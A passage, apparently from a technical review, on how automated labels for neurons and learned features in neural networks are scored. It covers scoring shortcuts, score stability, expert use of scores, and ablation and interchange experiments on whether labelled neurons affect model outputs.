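The researchers also checked whether each measure could identify the correct label among many wrong ones. They took a classifier with 1,000 output neurons, one for each class, and scored every neuron with every class name. On their scale, 1 means that every correct pairing outscored every incorrect one. Top-and-random correlation reached 0.999, and correlation over all inputs did equally well. They then added 400 units and labels for broader categories, so that both a narrow label and a broad one could seem to fit the same neuron. Correlation over all inputs still reached 0.94, but top-and-random correlation fell to 0.44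 and recall to 0.08. Top-and-random scores are therefore quite good for distinguishing a dog neuron from a car neuron, but often not for deciding whether the right label is "dog" or "animal".

These results may not carry over to hidden neurons, because the second experiment mostly used output neurons, which may behave differently. In the first experiment, the researchers made labels too broad by adding random inputs, whereas a real label is more likely to be too broad by naming a real broader category. When they used such categories for one classifier's output neurons, top-and-random correlation detected the error for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% for random additions, which is still well short of a pass. Passing also does not prove that a measure is good. Cosine similarity passed both tests, but its ability to pick out correct labels collapsed when the researchers added the same constant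 to every activation, a change that the next layer of a network could easily cancel out.

### Scoring well without reading the label

The problems so far arise even if the scoring model follows the label faithfully. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* raises the possibility that the model doesn't need to read the label, because the way a pipeline builds its test can reveal the answers.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 learned features in GPT-2 small. Passages on which a feature fired were usually 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. The correct marks therefore almost always included that token, while the marks on the negative passages almost never did. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that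 had read the labels.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so the study reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. Their exact positions on negative passages depend on a guess about which version of the pipeline ran. If the positions were random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, which is not clearly better than that of the language models. But another rule, which used only the number of marks and so did not depend on the guess, scored 0.969.

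The same study found a different giveaway in EleutherAI's current code. Every negative passage had a mark at the same position, compared with 4.3% of the positive passages. Answering "yes" whenever that position had no mark gave an accuracy of 0.978. These tests involved learned features, but the flaw is in how the code chooses and marks passages, so it would also affect neuron labels scored with the same code and settings.

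For neurons themselves, the study used data that OpenAI had released for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The data list each neuron's five excerpts with the highest activations first. A rule that predicted uniform activity on those five and none on the others had an average simulation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule. The result shows how much of the score can come from identifying the relevant excerpts, without knowing which tokens in them activate the neuron. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation at every token would have scored 0.288.

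Scoring models may not use a shortcut even when one exists. In the stored fuzzing tests for 50 of the features, each language model judged 16 passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. The models got most of these right, but 16 passages are too few to show whether they use the rule. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting the marks also worked well, which could mean that they used the count or that those features were easier to recognise.

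Training a scorer on such passages is riskier. In the study, a small model trained to predict activations from the label and the passage scored 0.526 on features left out of its training data. The same model trained without any labels scored 0.438. A small scorer trained on data like this could therefore reach most of its expected performance without using the labels.

### What the scores measure once the shortcuts are gone

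Results from a fairer test in the same study are good evidence that explanation scores can measure the label. The test used 49 of the learned features and 64-token passages from ordinary web text. Each passage started at a random point, so the strongest activation could fall anywhere in it. Guessing the same position for every feature now scored at most 0.015.

The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. The average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when each feature was given another feature's label. Both runs used the same passages, so the difference must have come from the labels rather than the way the passages were cut. Most of the score came from predicting which tokens within a passage would activate the feature, rather than recognising the relevant passages.

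Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones, so it used the labels too. But it did no better than a rule that was given the best single position for each feature in advance.

The evidence for neurons is similar, though it comes from OpenAI's original excerpts rather than the repaired passages. On the 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, Jev scored 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with labels from other neurons, and the real label did better for 334 neurons. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the choice of excerpts, so the order of the excerpts cannot explain this difference either.

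The shortcuts may not have distorted rankings much. Jev's scores for the 49 features were higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages (0.478 on average) than on the repaired ones, but both sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). The study did not show any harm to the ranking, but it warned that its test might miss a partial reordering. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that other choices in a pipeline can change which features rank highest.

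These results answer the objection that a score has nothing to do with the label, but not Huang and colleagues' objection. A label can beat another unit's label and still be inaccurate. For the dog neuron, "animal" and "dog" are both inaccurate, but either would easily beat "legal clauses". The repaired test also used only about five random passages per feature, so it would usually miss a label's rare false matches, as the original scoring did. With a correlation of 0.331, even the best linear rescaling of Jev's predictions would account for only about 11% of the variation in a typical feature's activations.

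### Checking a label before relying on it

The engineer can check whether a label is too broad by collecting a few pictures that fit it and seeing whether the neuron fires. With the dog neuron's precision of 0.40, five dog pictures have a 99% chance of including at least one that doesn't make it fire, while five random pictures have only a 30% chance of including one that contradicts the label. The check works just as well when fitting pictures are rare, as long as she can find or generate them. For a language model, she can write a few sentences around words that match the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

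Checking whether the label is too narrow takes more work, because it requires looking at what else activates the neuron, including inputs that activate it less strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* estimated how much of a vision neuron's total effect comes from its strongest activations. The 15 pictures that MILAN uses to write a label accounted for 0.258% of the effect on average, and the top 100 pictures for 1.522%. A label based on so few pictures could describe them all correctly and still miss most of what the neuron responds to.

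In image models, researchers can often avoid sampling. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method for vision neurons, uses SigLIP to predict activations across all the validation images of ImageNet or Places365, which are standard photograph collections, and reports the ordinary correlation. SigLIP's predictions may be wrong, but the score includes the many images on which the neuron is weakly active or inactive.

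When judging each input is expensive, it still makes sense to sample high activations more often, provided that the score calculation corrects for the oversampling. *Beyond Top Activations* does this for human ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reports that choosing the most informative pictures and correcting for that choice cut the cost about thirtyfold compared with uniform random sampling. A better way of combining the raters' answers cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The top-and-random scores published with many neuron labels have no such correction, so an engineer would have to test the labels she plans to use.

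## Whether scores are stable enough to choose neurons by

An engineer with thousands of labels will probably read only the highest-scoring ones. This saves her time if a second run of the pipeline would put much the same labels at the top. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which examines learned features rather than neurons, describes a feature that got nearly identical labels in five runs on the same corpus, such as "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18.

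### Scoring the same features again

The researchers used learned features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- The random draw. Each of five draws took ten passages from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new label from them.
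- The corpus. They used the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- The explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording. They scored each label alongside three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, and the score is high if the passages rated highest also activate the feature most.

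To measure stability, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and about 0 if a feature's own scores differ as much as the scores of different features do. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call values under 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Pythia first and Apertus second.

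| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more stable than they are, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar values for Pythia (0.80 and 0.87). After a new draw, however, almost none of the original differences between features remained.

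The low values for a change of corpus partly reflect real differences, since a feature may be clearer in one kind of text than in another. One Pythia feature got a label about bacteria and infection on the Pile and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both labels had high simulation scores. Features also can't be scored on a corpus where they never fire, and 68 of the 258 features that fired on the Pile were silent on at least one of the other three corpora. An engineer should therefore score labels on text similar to the text her model fails on.

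Fuzzing was unstable even when only the wording changed. However, its average score in these experiments was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test hardly distinguished between features, so there was little meaningful ranking to preserve.

### Whether the same features come out on top

The researchers also compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. Two lists of ten picked at random from Pythia's 239 features would share 0.4 features on average. The top tens from two draws, ranked by simulation score, shared slightly fewer. Ranking by detection score doubled the overlap for Pythia, though still to less than one feature, and gave only chance overlap for Apertus. Ranking by fuzzing score gave the most overlap, with two or three shared features. When only the wording changed, the simulation lists shared about seven features for Pythia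 and nine for Apertus.

Average scores can hide changes in which features rank highest. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the top-scoring features changed almost completely. Comparing the labels can't replace rescoring either, as the algebra feature shows.

The instability also affects comparisons between whole sets of features. Of the variance due to the pipeline and the autoencoder's design, the researchers attributed at most 15% to the design. The largest gap between two designs for Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

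### How far these results apply

Some of the instability may come from this set-up. The average simulation score across Pythia's features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and Apertus showed almost the same pattern over its five draws. If each feature's passages varied independently, chance could not move an average over so many features this far, so something must have shifted all the scores in a draw together. The intraclass correlation for draws counts such a shift as error, although adding the same amount to every score would not change the ranking. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the reliability of simulation to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still very low, as the overlap between the top tens suggests.

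The average detection score barely moved, but the test used only ten passages that activated the feature and ten that did not. A single changed judgement moves a feature's score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores across features. EleutherAI's original version used 70 passages and should be steadier.

Scores from other procedures can agree much better. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found similar rankings of 49 learned features when it kept the labels fixed and used a different scoring model. Reliability therefore depends heavily on the procedure, so an engineer cannot assume that her own scores are as unstable as those in the table or as stable as those of the 49 features.

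None of these figures measures how stable scores are for neurons. Neuron scores could be less stable, because a neuron that fires on both dog faces and cupcakes might get a label about dogs from one draw and about cupcakes from the next. They could also be more stable, because many neurons are active more often than learned features, which gives a test more activations to predict. She would have to repeat the scoring on her own neurons to find out.

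### How instability limits prediction

Noise in a score limits how well it can predict anything else, including usefulness. The classical formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

The true correlation is the one we would observe if neither the scores nor the measure of usefulness had random error. It cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Detection scores on Pythia have a reliability of 0.18, so their observed correlation with usefulness could be at most √0.18 = 0.42, even if usefulness were measured perfectly. If the measure of usefulness had a reliability of 0.5, the limit would fall to 0.30.

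A correlation of 0.42, the cap, would still help the engineer choose labels. Suppose that scores and usefulness follow normal distributions and she reads the ten highest-scoring labels out of 250. Those labels would be about 0.9 standard deviations more useful than average, compared with 2.2 if she could choose by usefulness directly. But 0.42 is the best case, which requires the stable part of the score to track usefulness perfectly.

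The formula assumes that errors in the score are random and unrelated to the true scores, the outcome, or errors in measuring the outcome. The reliability estimate also has to come from a similar group of units, because the same amount of noise lowers reliability less when the units' true scores vary more.

The draw experiment may break the assumption about errors, because every draw produced a new label. If one draw yields a better label, both the label's score and its usefulness may rise. The intraclass correlation treats the rise in score as error, but it is a real difference between labels. The cap of 0.42 therefore applies more safely to which neurons are worth examining than to which labels are useful. To measure how reliable scores are for choosing labels, the engineer would keep each label fixed and test it repeatedly on new passages.

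Averaging over repeated draws raises the cap. If one draw has reliability R, the average of m draws has reliability

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

provided that the errors are independent from draw to draw. The table applies this to the two reliabilities for detection.

| Draws averaged | Reliability, starting at 0.18 | Cap | Reliability, starting at 0.07 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
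| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Averaging scores can't make them predict usefulness if the two are unrelated. If scores mostly reflect how simple a neuron is, averaging twenty draws will give the engineer a reliable ranking of neurons by simplicity.

### Checking and improving stability

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a stability check to run before relying on scores. The check repeats the pipeline with one factor changed, preferably the random draw, then computes the intraclass correlation and the overlap between the top-ranked sets. Scores pass if the correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap is at least twice chance level.

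The second threshold is too lenient for choosing individual units. With 239 features, two top-ten lists can pass while sharing less than one feature on average, as the detection lists for Pythia did. An engineer who plans to read only ten labels should ask for much more overlap. The five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model, or 25 per feature, so she could run the check more easily on a shortlist than on every neuron in a large model.

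For neurons in image models, people can replace the language model as judges, but they are expensive and also make mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* estimates that having three people check one label against every picture in a dataset would cost about $600. The paper's cost-saving methods reduced the total for the planned study from $108,000 to $720, or from $600 to $4 per label.

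Most of the saving comes from showing raters the most informative pictures, a technique called *importance sampling*. The researchers chose pictures with probabilities roughly proportional to

|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP prediction|

where SigLIP predicts whether the picture fits the label. They then gave less weight to pictures that this rule had made more likely to appear. In tests on neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, choosing by activation alone worked less well but still beat random sampling, so the approach is useful even without a model like SigLIP.

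The remaining saving comes from how the researchers combined the raters' answers. On five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one picture in 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater will wrongly say that about 130 of the others do too.

The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule, which takes the rarity of the concept into account. Suppose the concept has a 1% chance of being in any picture. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote counts the picture as a match, but Bayes' rule gives it only a 6% chance of being one. Three yeses raise the chance to 75%. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for a vague label that confuses everybody in the same way. The researchers also tried replacing the fixed 1% with SigLIP's prediction, but then SigLIP's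 errors can affect a score that is meant to reflect human judgment.

### How three experts used the scores

Even a stable score helps only if people use it well. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers a visual tool for checking the labels of 16,384 learned features in Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool showed passages that activated it, labels from three language models, and each label's scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity in meaning to the passages. Each researcher spent about two hours deciding which labels were good and whether each bad label was due to the explainer or the feature.

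The experts hardly used the scores. One ignored them, believing they reflected the ambiguity of the passages rather than the quality of the label. Another said the scores had little influence on any decision. The third used them to confirm that labels were good, but never changed a judgement because of them. When a score was below chance, this expert looked at the passages again and found no new pattern.

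The scores still influenced the work indirectly, because the tool could set aside features with low average scores before anyone inspected them. It also displayed the highest-scoring label for each feature when experts compared two features.

Kim and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that sorted features into five categories using scores and the similarity between features. On 233 features the experts had inspected, the rule had an average F1 of 0.36 across the categories. The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the features each had examined. But when a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the remaining features, the combined results fell to between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the rule.

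The rule did particularly badly on features that fired on passages with no coherent pattern, classifying 58% of them as well explained. This probably makes the scores look weaker than they are, because the rule accepted features with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing would earn 0.5. The reference answers also came from one of the researchers behind the tool, who consulted a language model's suggestions. The experts agreed with each other only moderately to substantially (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66). A study that measured usefulness by such judgements would have noise in both the outcome and the score.

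One fault the experts found would not show up in any single label's score. A feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. Each label looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the odd division only when comparing the two features. An engineer investigating mistakes on the word "state" could easily read the "sta" label and examine the wrong feature.

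## Whether a well-labelled neuron affects the model's output

A neuron may have an accurate label and a stable score even though the model never uses the information it carries. For example, thousands of neurons in a language model may respond to years, while later layers use the output of only some of them. The others respond to years just as reliably, but editing them would not correct the model's mistakes.

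Observing activations cannot show which neurons affect the model's output, since neurons that affect it and neurons that don't may fire on exactly the same inputs. An engineer has to change a neuron's activation and see whether the output changes.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

Huang and colleagues found that many high-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons were inaccurate on new sentences. They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. Their test, the *interchange intervention*, replaces a neuron's activation with its activation from a different input. They illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year.

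1. Run the model on a *source* sentence, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a *base* sentence, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded activation and let the rest of the computation run on.
3. Look at the next word. Without the swap, the model answers 2024. If the neuron tells the rest of the model which year it is reading, the answer should change to 2001.

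If b is the base sentence, s the source sentence and a(s) the activation recorded in step 1, the label passes when

output(b, with the neuron set to a(s)) = output(s)

for every pair of sentences. In practice the researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. They only use tasks that the model already performs perfectly, so a wrong answer after the swap cannot come from the model's own weakness at the task.

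The experiments covered six concepts, which together account for about 80,000 of the labels. Each concept had two tasks because neurons with the same vague label may have different functions. For example, one neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers, while another compares them.

| Concept | Share of all labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year is before or after another |
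| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb into the past tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the place a politician governed |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense; name the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with its subject; choose a matching pronoun |

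For each task, Huang and colleagues filled a template with at least 30 different words or phrases and randomly paired the resulting sentences to make 256 pairs. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the tokens that name the concept, such as the year. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

They swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of those available up to all of them, and chose the groups in three ways:

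- By label and score, starting with the neurons that had the highest simulation scores for a label about the concept.
- By activation, starting with the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens in the test sentences and least active on the other tokens.
- At random.

### What the labels missed and the activations found

Choosing neurons by label and score worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where the labels beat chance but still did far worse than activations measured on the test sentences. Huang and colleagues conclude that using these labels to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as picking neurons at random.

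A shortage of relevant labels may partly explain this failure. Only 0.3% of labels concern time expressions, while the smallest group in the experiment was 1% of the neurons. Unless the time labels were concentrated in the layers under test, most neurons in even the smallest group must have had labels about something else. The one concept for which the labels succeeded, numbers, also has the most labels. But scarcity is not the whole explanation, because verbs account for 9% of labels and the labels did no better than chance there.

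The experiment also doesn't test a label's score separately from its content. A neuron entered the group early if its label mentioned the concept and had a high score, so the poor result doesn't show whether, among neurons with labels about numbers, those with higher scores have larger effects. An engineer who has searched the labels for "number" and wants to know which neurons to examine first would need that comparison.

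Choosing neurons by activation did much better on all the tasks. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. This ranking is itself close to an explanation score, since it rates how well "number" or "verb" fits each neuron. Unlike the published scores, it uses the task's sentences, including all the tokens on which the neuron should not activate, and it rates every neuron for the same concept rather than for the label GPT-4 gave it. So activations can help find neurons that affect the output, at least in groups, but GPT-4's labels together with scores from ten excerpts of general text failed to do so.

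An engineer who already suspects that a particular concept is involved in the model's mistakes can use the better method without neuron labels. She collects inputs on which the model fails, marks the tokens that express the concept, and ranks the neurons by how selectively they fire on those tokens. Labels would still be useful if she did not know which concept to suspect, but the experiment did not test that case.

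Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. In the first layer, they succeeded by changing 20% of the neurons, which is over a thousand. In the middle and later layers, swapping neurons had an effect only when they did it in several consecutive layers at once. If a mistake depends on a group this large, the label of any one neuron is little help in repairing it.

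### Effects at low activations

A label written from a neuron's strongest activations may also miss the ones that affect the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* estimated the size of this problem by setting the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measuring the change on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The measure combines accuracy with *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability:

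Impact = ½ × [(C₁ − C₀) / total correct + (L₀ − L₁) / total loss]

C is 1 if the model classifies the picture correctly and 0 otherwise, and L is the loss on the picture. The subscript 1 means with the neuron and 0 means without it. Both totals are for the intact model over all the pictures. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly and has a total loss of 1,000. On one picture, removing a neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. The neuron's impact on that picture is ½ × (1/800 + 1/1,000), or about 0.0011.

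To see how the impact is spread, the researchers sorted the pictures by how strongly they activated the neuron and computed

Top impact = Σ |impact| over the most activating pictures / Σ |impact| over all pictures

If every picture mattered equally, the top 10% of pictures would account for 10% of the impact. The table gives the averages for neurons in the first and last groups of layers, and for all neurons.

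| Most activating pictures | Share of pictures | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 most activating pictures have between eight and nine times the impact of 15 typical pictures. But labels written from so few pictures miss nearly all of the impact, especially in the first layer, where it is spread almost evenly across pictures.

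One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on the pictures that activate it most would mention only the snow. An engineer investigating mistakes about dogs would overlook the neuron, even though the label accurately described those pictures.

These percentages probably overstate how much low activations matter for mistakes. Top impact adds up absolute changes in loss, so small changes on thousands of pictures count even if they alter none of the model's answers. A neuron could have most of its measured impact at low activations and still change answers mainly at high ones. To check, the engineer could ablate the neuron on only her misclassified pictures and count how many answers change.

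### Whether selective neurons matter more

Researchers studied a related question in image classifiers long before language models wrote labels. They asked whether the neurons that are easiest to describe are also the ones a network depends on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class of picture:

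Selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that fires on only one class is easy to label, and the name of that class would usually score highly as an explanation, although selectivity is not itself an explanation score.

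Morcos and colleagues set each neuron to zero and recorded how much the network's loss increased. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity and the increase in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons hardly increased the loss. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reported that removing the most selective neurons from a fully trained ResNet-50 was less damaging than removing random ones.

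Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall performance but objected that an average over all classes can hide large losses on a few. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place, and then removed a neuron that detects beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

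For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers also removed random directions in the space of activations, each a mixture of many neurons, and found less damage to individual classes. They needed this comparison because, with 365 classes, the worst-affected class will show some drop whatever one removes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all.

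When Zhou and colleagues looked at the worst-affected class instead of the average, the relationship with selectivity reversed, and removing more selective neurons did more damage. Removing neurons with a higher IoU, the Network Dissection score, also did more damage, although this relationship was weaker. This is unusually direct evidence about neurons because it compares an explanation score with a causal effect. It supports using the score to find neurons that matter for some particular class, but not to find those that matter most overall.

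Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the concepts a neuron matches can be used to predict which class depends on it most. They trained a simple classifier on each neuron's IoU with every concept in three copies of the network, then tested it on two other copies. It predicted the correct class for 38.7% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. The concepts are therefore informative, but an engineer who relied on the predictions would still be wrong about most neurons.

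Measuring the damage from removing a neuron identifies neurons that help the model give right answers, whereas she is looking for those that lead it to wrong ones. Removing a neuron that leads to wrong answers should improve accuracy on the failing inputs. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, accuracy on a few classes did improve slightly after a removal, but these classes had no meaningful connection with what the neuron detected, so its label would have been little help in predicting which classes would improve.

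### Training networks with fewer selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removing neurons from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. They instead changed how the network learns, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

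A negative α discourages selective neurons and a positive α encourages them.

In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. A smaller network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25% in ResNet18 at the strongest setting.

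The networks had learned to work without much of their selectivity, rather than just spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixture of activations, and found that its selectivity had fallen too.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed neuron, but one that already has such a neuron may depend on it. The engineer is working with a finished network, so the class-by-class damage is more relevant to her. The training experiments do show that she cannot assume every model will have neurons like this. How much a labelled neuron matters also depends partly on how the model was trained. Zhou and colleagues found that *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, greatly reduced the damage that removing any single neuron in the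 layer could do.

The evidence from language models is more limited and also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe one study in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. They also report that when other researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a text is positive or negative, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed.

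### Selectivity and causal effect measured separately

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard, measured both properties for ten neurons in a version of CLIP. The neurons had labels such as "fire", "sailboat" and "Arabic alphabet". Selectivity here means how well the neuron's activation separates pictures of the concept from other pictures, with 1 for perfect separation. For the causal effect, Bocini set the neuron to zero, then doubled it, and measured how far each change moved the *embedding*, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents the whole picture:

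Shift = distance between the changed and original embeddings / length of the original embedding

He averaged the two shifts over pictures of the concept and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

All ten neurons had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000, but their causal effects on CLIP's output ranged from 0.084 for "mushrooms" to 0.310 for "fashion model", an almost fourfold difference. The engineer could not have used selectivity to identify the neurons with larger effects.

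The study cannot show whether selectivity predicts causal effect more generally, because Bocini chose the neurons for their high selectivity and did not compare them with less selective ones. A shift in the embedding also does not necessarily change any answer, let alone cause a mistake. In addition, Bocini describes the Arabic neuron as having zero causality but lists its effect as 0.207, which is above the average of 0.187 for the ten neurons.

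### What ablation can miss

Most of these results depend on removing neurons, but a neuron may be involved in the model's answer even if removing it changes nothing. One reason is redundancy. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" whenever the sum of two neurons is at least 1, and both produce 1 on a picture of a dog. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so each appears to have no effect, but removing both changes the answer.

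Real networks show signs of this redundancy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than removing each one separately did in total. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the 2018 paper's own experiments agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed one neuron at a time, but suggested that selective neurons are mildly beneficial when they removed many. The weak correlations from single removals may therefore understate how much selective neurons contribute. Redundancy could also explain why swapping one neuron in GPT-2 XL had no effect, since the other neurons would still carry the original year.

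Later layers might also compensate for an ablated neuron. Units that normally respond weakly could respond more strongly and restore much of the missing signal. The ablation would then measure how well the network performs without the neuron, rather than what the neuron does when present. This possibility is a reason for caution about small effects, but none of the experiments above measured compensation, so it is not an established explanation for them.

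An ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance by giving it a value that it would rarely or never have. Later layers did not learn to handle such a value, and the output may suffer for that reason alone. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Neurons in these networks are often silent, so zero can be a common value, while the exact average hardly ever occurs. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron with different replacement values may therefore disagree about how much it matters.

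The interchange intervention avoids part of this problem because it inserts only values that the neuron produced on real inputs. The combination of values may still be unnatural, with one neuron responding to 2000 while the rest respond to 2023.

For the classifier that learned to read class names printed on its pictures, the engineer could make the combination of activations more natural by swapping them between near-identical inputs. She would run the classifier on a misclassified picture, but give the neurons with labels about text the activations they had on the same picture without the printed word. She would then count how often this corrects the classifier's answer. Repeating the test with equally many random neurons, and with the neurons whose activations differ most between the two pictures, would show whether the labels had helped her find the neurons that matter.

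## Labels and scores based on a neuron's effect on outputs

An engineer could not tell from the label "full stops" whether the neuron promotes capital letters or helps to count sentences. She could instead label the neuron by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to write such output-centric labels and compares the results with ordinary labels on several thousand learned features and on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer.

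### Two ways to write a label from the output

A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, v, multiplied by its activation, to the running state from which the model will compute the logits. *Vocabulary projection* estimates which tokens this favours, without running the model on any text:

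w = W × LayerNorm(v)

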